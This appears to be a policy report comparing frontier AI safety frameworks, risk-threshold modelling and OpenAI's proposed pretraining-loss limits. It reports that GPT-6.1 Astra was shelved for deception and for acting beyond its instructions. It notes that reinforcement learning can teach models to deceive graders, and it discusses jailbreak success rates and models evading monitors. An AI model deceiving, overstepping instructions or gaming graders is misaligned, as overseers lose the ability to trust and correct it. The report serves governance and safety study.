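Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was especially concerned about the old policy's effect on Anthropic's own judgement. If evaluators see a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, they can easily declare it crossed when that means installing $20 million of filters. But if it means a year's pause that costs $10 billion, everyone involved has a strong reason to emphasize the 60 percent chance that it hasn't. A developer close to a capability threshold can avoid extra duties by reading ambiguous results generously, which is harder for outsiders to detect than trimming a training run to stay under the European threshold.

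Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic but did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The episode is consistent with that concern but does not prove it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was an early step towards assessing risk without first deciding whether a threshold had been crossed.

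The next levels would also have been much harder to meet, because they implied protecting models against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible". The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

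Anthropic's third reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Karnofsky added that a company that stopped before it could prove the danger would look alarmist and might help its competitors raise money.

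This reasoning is plausible for a pause of several years, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Short pauses don't appear to make a company fall behind. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and in November its newest model was still one of the two strongest on Epoch's index.

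### Credibility and self-assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried mainly that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of that commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The reaction would probably be weaker if Anthropic acknowledged in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptably high and defended the release anyway. They were less troubled than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

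The change also reduced trust in Anthropic. Many people had understood the policy as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company will find it harder to convince people that its new promises will last, because it revised an earlier one when it became inconvenient. Competitors that copied the original policy could also weaken their own without introducing Risk Reports.

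Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to withhold, so it will be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed a lower legal compute threshold.

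Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which they did not expect. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk it was adding. Instead, it admitted that it would not pause alone and offered something else. They think this was the most honest choice. They also value the reports' coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

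### OpenAI's thresholds and the model it shelved

OpenAI still uses capability thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework does not use the compute thresholds set in law, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal compliance. OpenAI's commitments are also conditional, because it has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

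In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, so it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Days before OpenAI announced its new safety practices, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

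On 1 September OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. OpenAI released the model two days later, starting with a limited set of organisations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

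The threshold required OpenAI to add safeguards but didn't specify how much protection was enough. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone making ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder. It judged that these measures together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

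On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. That independence would have made its deception and overreach more dangerous.

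The decision seems to have rested on judgement rather than a published threshold. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level less than four weeks earlier, but the objection to GPT-6.1 was to how it behaved. The "bar" may have been a number, since OpenAI had tightened its internal thresholds for alignment tests that summer, but the company does not appear to have published one or cited a High or Critical threshold as the reason. The Critical level may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI says models with such cyber capabilities must meet a very high standard of alignment.

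OpenAI is also moving towards broader assessment. On the day the company confirmed the cancellation, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases, like those for nuclear plants, as a long-term aim. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests among the controls on a model's internal use before its release.

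### From promises to assessments

Anthropic's change brought more models under regular assessment. Under the tiers, Anthropic mainly had to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a model just below one needed no new safeguards. Anthropic now has to discuss such a model in its Risk Reports, including how its dangers combine with its safeguards. It can also admit that a risk has grown without triggering a pause, so it has less reason to explain away the evidence. Both changes help where risk rises smoothly and tests cannot locate a threshold.

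Anthropic gave up its advance commitment to stop if a model crossed a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready. Outsiders could ask whether the company had kept that commitment, but Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were ready, and the commitment to stop had an exception. The loss is therefore smaller than the old wording suggests. Still, an employee who wanted to delay a release could once point to a rule, and now has to persuade the executives who will make the decision that a delay would do more good than harm.

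The new policy therefore provides for continuous assessment of risk, but it does not require Anthropic to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable or to get an inspector's permission, as a British nuclear operator must. SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework may do little to hold Anthropic to the policy, because Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document. The penalty also gives any company a reason to promise less.

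## Thresholds derived from expected harm

Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate how much risk its models pose, but the company has not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk in advance. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with that limit. A regulator or company would set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it. Those capabilities would become its capability thresholds.

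### Stating how much risk is too much

A *risk model* connects the two kinds of threshold. It sets out the steps by which an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm and assigns each step a probability. If five groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about one in 2,000. A regulator willing to tolerate one in 1,000 would set the capability threshold at the point where a model doubles each group's chance of success. Capability thresholds that ignore the likelihood of harm can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may be prepared for an attack.

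The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm itself rather than a proxy for it. They also express different dangers in the same units, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A company that commits to a threshold before it sees the risk estimate will find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. The acceptance criteria in the EU's Code of Practice also bind a company in advance, but they don't have to state a probability.

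The main objection to these thresholds is that risk estimates are still unreliable, because there is little data from past incidents and AI has too many uses to foresee. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different outside assessors estimate each step, so that nobody can easily skew the total estimate.

Choosing the limit is hard too, and other industries don't agree on one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. If an AI regulator applied the same limit separately to each of ten dangers, it would tolerate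 ten times as much total risk as if the limit covered all ten together.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, though they would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve. An estimate above the threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

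### From model access to damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure. Researchers choose scenarios, estimate the harm without AI, ask experts how test scores translate into help for attackers, and combine the answers in a simulation that preserves the experts' uncertainty. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the team estimated the damage from attacks by one class of criminal gang using ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year with a 6.4 percent success rate and $800,000 of damage per success, would cause about $102 million of damage a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that each gang member would earn about $210,000 before costs, which seemed plausible to them.

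*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to look for minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage per success. The paper's cyber model covers ten types of attack and assumes that AI increases the number of attempts. The table shows four of these types, for an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and available to the public.

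| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account access | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
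| Unknown flaws used against well-defended targets | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |

Together, the ten types add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. Nearly three quarters of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and fraud, and less than 1 percent comes from the most sophisticated attacks.

Only two of the inputs rest on measurements. The $500 billion baseline comes from a study that combined British and American surveys of victims with figures on security spending, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent success rate comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. Real companies have defenders who respond, so the test does not measure how often real attacks succeed.

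The rest are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the number of attempts and the damage for each type so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion. They also guessed how many extra attempts AI would cause.

By a rough comparison, the division could be far off. In the baseline, ransomware and similar break-ins account for $155 billion a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024, and its own example implies total damage of about five times the ransom, which would put the damage near $4 billion. Some ransoms go unrecorded and large companies may lose more through disruption, but these would have to explain an almost fortyfold gap.

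The model also omits two effects that work in opposite directions. The first is the benefit of AI that helps defenders. If such AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The second is any help that AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, it would add another $16 billion.

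### Release conditions and a tenfold error

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the public-access figure by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model. These factors, which are also guesses, are 2 for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards, and about 0.5 to 0.6 for public access with safety filters. For access limited to vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

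The next table shows how the results change across the confidence interval for the baseline. The last row gives the share of public exposure that could remain if added harm had to stay below $1 billion a year.

| | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
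| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Exposure allowed | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

A tenfold change in the baseline changes the allowed exposure tenfold. At the low end, a company could comply by blocking 93 percent of the exposure, but at the high end it would have to block more than 99 percent. The finding that public access exceeds $1 billion holds across this range, and would hold even if the guesses about extra attempts were also ten times too high. The finding that vetted access passes would reverse if vetted customers' exposure factors were ten times higher, because the middle estimate would then be $3.2 billion.

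The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes, including nearly two million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the $1 billion figure only as an order of magnitude. Exceeding it does not show that a model poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term.

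Estimates this rough may be more useful for a continuous duty than for a threshold. In the middle column, safety filters prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year. Even if that figure were a hundred times too high, filters costing less than $286 million a year would still be worth installing. The NRC uses the same reasoning when it applies its price per person-rem to shielding.

### The proposed cyber threshold

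Anterola and colleagues propose that companies add safeguards as soon as a model completes AISI's simulated attack even once on a budget of 100 million tokens. They do not derive this cyber threshold from the dollar figures above, and they say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed, because the first completed attacks mark a real change in capability. They calculate that a publicly available model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, almost entirely through common crimes, so a threshold set at $1 billion would apply to much weaker models.

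The change may be less abrupt than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed two, but failing all ten is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 30 percent. Over several generations, the average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 to 22. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times as often.

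Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how many times evaluators run the test. The rule requires the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, but under the researchers' method, a single success always meets that condition. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would cross the threshold 40 percent of the time in ten attempts and 92 percent of the time in 50. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, which makes companies' results comparable, but the number would still be arbitrary.

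GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview crossed this threshold in April 2026, so it probably no longer separates the leading models from one another. The proposal includes higher thresholds for finding software flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended systems, but gives no figures for them.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in deaths and divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. Planning has little room to improve, because current models already do very well on tests of it. If a novice's chance of completing that stage is 90 percent, perfect advice would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. Stages that require laboratory skill or physical materials have far more room to improve. The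 overall chance is also higher when an attacker has more than one route available. For example, two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 19 percent chance that at least one works.

Real attacks are so rare that nobody can check these probabilities against outcomes. Anthropic's trials with experts compare how well people write laboratory protocols with and without a model. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

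Anterola and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet set a biological threshold. They describe one that would apply if a simulation based on expert estimates showed attackers' chances of success rising by some factor, perhaps two, mainly because of gains at the practical stages. No one has published the stage-by-stage estimates the simulation would need.

### Automated AI research

The threshold for automated research is based on the speed of progress because the harms of such research are too unfamiliar to model. A company would cross it if AI made its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. This reconciles Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress, which adds one extra year of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate for "several months", which adds four extra months of progress each month,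 or one extra year after three months.

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The model scored 161, up 16 points from the 145 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. The gain equals 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of 30 points in that time.

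A company that permanently tripled its speed would never cross this threshold, even though after a year it would have made twice the extra progress that the rule's three-month burst requires. The rule also triggers late, because a model's contribution to research appears only in its successors' scores.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

The cyber model's simple multiplication cannot easily show how attackers and defenders affect each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks instead. These networks represent each uncertain factor as a node and specify how its probabilities depend on the nodes that influence it. New evidence about one node then changes the estimates for the others.

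Their example is phishing. In an experiment they cite, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in emails from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. If 30 percent of phishing emails were of the more effective kind, the overall click rate would be 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 12, or about 25 percent. If a new model raised the share to 60 percent, the click rate would rise to about 37 percent. The network can also be used to infer the likely source of a click. With the original share, an email that someone had clicked on would have a 66 percent chance of being of the more effective kind. Further nodes could represent defences such as spam filters and staff training.

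A network needs many more estimates as it grows. A node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 1,024 combinations of those states. Jackson and colleagues set no numerical threshold in their paper on these networks and say that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities.

### The state of risk modelling

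*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. One problem is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent. In the ten-step task with 80 percent accuracy per step, the chance of completing every step is 11 percent if the steps are independent, but 80 percent if they always succeed or fail together. Another problem is that researchers can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals may be lower bounds, while a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough needs an upper bound.

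Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce, so researchers have begun to use language models in their place. The workshop's participants were divided on this practice. The simulated experts are built on the same technology as the systems whose risk they estimate. In some studies their estimates have closely tracked those of human experts, but researchers have not yet shown that the estimates are accurate.

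Participants saw more promise in comparing several imperfect risk models. Two risk models might produce different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard preventing the most harm. That would be enough to choose between safeguards, though not to show that an AI model's risk is below a threshold.

### What could replace the survivor data

The NRC's figure of 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem is based largely on decades of health data from people who received different doses. An equivalent figure for AI would require knowing who had access to which model, what they did with it, and how much harm they would have done without it.

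Controlled trials come closest to measuring how much a model adds to expected harm. Researchers give some participants a model and others none, then compare how well they do. This is practical for phishing, where researchers would need about 3,800 emails in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 12 percent that Anterola and colleagues assume. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent in the success rate of a laboratory task would take about 2,300 people in each group, far more than anyone is likely to put through months of laboratory work. Trials also measure only success at a task, so someone still has to estimate how many people would attempt it in earnest.

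Incident records measure actual harm but seldom show what AI contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites such records, including an OECD monitor, to conclude that AI risks are turning into recurring harms. A count of incidents does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many people tried to misuse a model and failed. Reporting is also incomplete. The FBI received complaints of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the estimated global total. The incident reports that Europe and California now require could help if they record which model was involved and what it did.

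For common cybercrime, a usable estimate might be a few years away if police, insurers and AI companies combined their records. They would have to start soon, because attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison, are becoming harder to find. For biological weapons and loss of control, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and the workshop report describe a lack of historical data that better record-keeping cannot fix. A rem of radiation does the same damage today as it did in 1945, but even a good estimate of harm from AI would soon be out of date, because next year's models will have different abilities and face different defences.

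## OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss

Even if nobody can estimate how much harm a model will cause, its developer can measure how capable it is and stop at an agreed point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Lower loss means better prediction, so a model crosses a loss limit by going below it.

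### Calculating the loss

Researchers measure pretraining loss by giving a model text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigns to each actual next token. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the loss is −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens in a program probabilities of 90, 80, 50 and 10 percent. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is a loss of 0.83, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.3, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the last token 20 percent and the others the same probabilities, the loss falls to 0.66. Most of the loss comes from the one hard token, so a modest change in the average can reflect a large improvement on the hardest parts of a text.

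Pachocki argues that this kind of prediction is the main source of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mostly put it to use. Loss also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold doesn't account for. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the AI company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best freely downloadable base models, with about a fiftieth of the computation. A compute threshold could cover DeepSeek's model but not Magic's, while a limit on loss would treat them alike.

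### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table gives the main figures from Pachocki's essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities they imply if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

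| Point on the curve | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Loss has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

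The new rate is based on less than a year of data. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. The post expresses doubt that the acceleration is an artefact. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess about where the next important abilities lie, not a known point of danger.

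### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in more general terms. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

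Altman and Brockman would keep these limits even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

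Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not give a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026) called it "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay. This criticism would be fair if companies could raise a limit whenever it became inconvenient, but not if they had to meet a test that someone else had set in advance, and so far no such test exists.

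Pretraining loss is also an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to human ability. It shows whether one model predicts text better than another, but not how far either exceeds people at research, persuasion or hacking. Someone would have to measure those abilities separately to find the loss at which they become too great, and training after pretraining can shift that point.

### Kaplan's reply

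On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to limits based on loss alone. One problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their values.

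Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, such as code that passes a test. The table shows some of Kaplan's examples, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
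|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. That gap is about 17 months of progress at the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic measured before Mythos Preview. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic similarly found that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

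Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning trains a model to get high scores, and the model can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend, including by deceiving the grader. If a cap led to more of this training, companies could comply with the cap while their models became harder to trust.

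In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models with the same loss still improved 52 percent as fast as the best ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The estimate comes from models that anyone can download, and Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for the leading companies. If it did, a cap would cut the Epoch index's rise from 14 points a year to about 7, so two years under the cap would bring roughly one year of normal progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into later training.

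Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has started to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

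These measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to define, as Anthropic's trouble deciding what counts as doubling the pace of research shows. Loss has the advantage that a company can measure it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning adds further abilities. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses later training, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. A reasonable compromise would be to use loss as an early check and to test for dangerous abilities and evasion after each later stage of training.

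### Movable limits on a smooth curve

Unlike the European and American compute thresholds, Pachocki's limits would require companies to stop. The limits are meant to make companies show that their safeguards work before going further, so the case for them does not depend on danger beginning at a particular loss. If risk rises smoothly, a limit at 0.70 makes as much sense as one at 0.71.

The distance between limits matters more than their exact position. If loss falls by r a year and safety tests take t years, development can continue without a pause only if successive limits are at least r × t apart. At 0.156 a year, three months of tests require a gap of about 0.04, and a nine-month laboratory trial requires about 0.12. The larger gap would take a model from 0.76 to 0.64, past the whole range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. Limits close enough together to catch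 those abilities would therefore force companies to pause development for the slower tests.

Equal reductions in loss may also produce different gains in capability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27 percent of the loss that better prediction could remove. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 64 percent. Regulators would have to set each new limit after seeing what models did at the last one, rather than fix the whole series now.

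The limits alone would not create a continuous duty like ALARP. A company with a loss of 0.75 and a limit of 0.70 could leave out a cheap safeguard without breaking the agreement, just as American radiation operators could between the steps of the NRC's proposed system. Pachocki's proposal controls how fast companies lower their pretraining loss. Reducing the risk from models they already have would require a separate duty.

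### What outsiders would have to check

Losses per token can't be compared directly between models that divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the token vocabulary at about 50,000 for GPT-3 and about 100,000 for GPT-4. If two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. That gap is larger than the one between 0.76 and 0.70, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem. Magic used such a measure to compare downloadable models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia on the same unseen texts.

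For closed models, an outside body would need to hold a secret test text and run each company's pretrained models on it, including unreleased ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily, but they are more concerned that companies could manipulate the result. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

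A company could also cheat in a way that is harder to notice, by training a model to give one token in every 500 a probability of about 10^−22, which would raise its measured loss from 0.69 to about 0.79. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to recover abilities its developer had hidden. There would also be honest disputes, for example over a model trained to predict several tokens at once.

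The monitoring milestone would need a number too. Suppose companies agreed that a monitoring system must miss fewer than one in 100 of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets this standard, auditors would have to see it catch 299 independent attempts in a row. Those attempts would come from an existing model, but the decision is about a more capable one, which may be better at evading monitors. Auditors would therefore need to build in a safety margin, perhaps by giving the existing model extra computation or information about how the monitoring works.

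Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Recent experience suggests that this would help, but that the public would still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. An auditor checking a limit on loss might partly avoid this problem by publishing only whether a model had crossed the limit.

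### If the safety evidence does not arrive

Under Pachocki's wording, companies would stay at a limit until the milestone was met. That could take a long time, because monitoring does not necessarily improve as models do. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay, reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models has become harder to monitor in some respects.

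Research would continue during the wait, and Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate better training methods they were not allowed to use at full scale. Competitors could steal those methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. If methods kept improving at the recent rate for a year, the first training run after the limit was lifted could take loss from 0.76 straight to about 0.60. The agreement should therefore lift only one limit at a time and require new evidence before lifting each one. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict progress in pretraining methods, but they favour limits on loss even without this because a temporary slowdown still gives safety researchers more time.

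Companies outside the agreement could continue past its limits. Magic says that a training run costing about $4 million produced a model that outperformed every publicly available base model on tests of prediction. Its methods are not public, but if similar ones spread, an agreement among a few large companies would cover a shrinking share of the developers able to reach a given loss.

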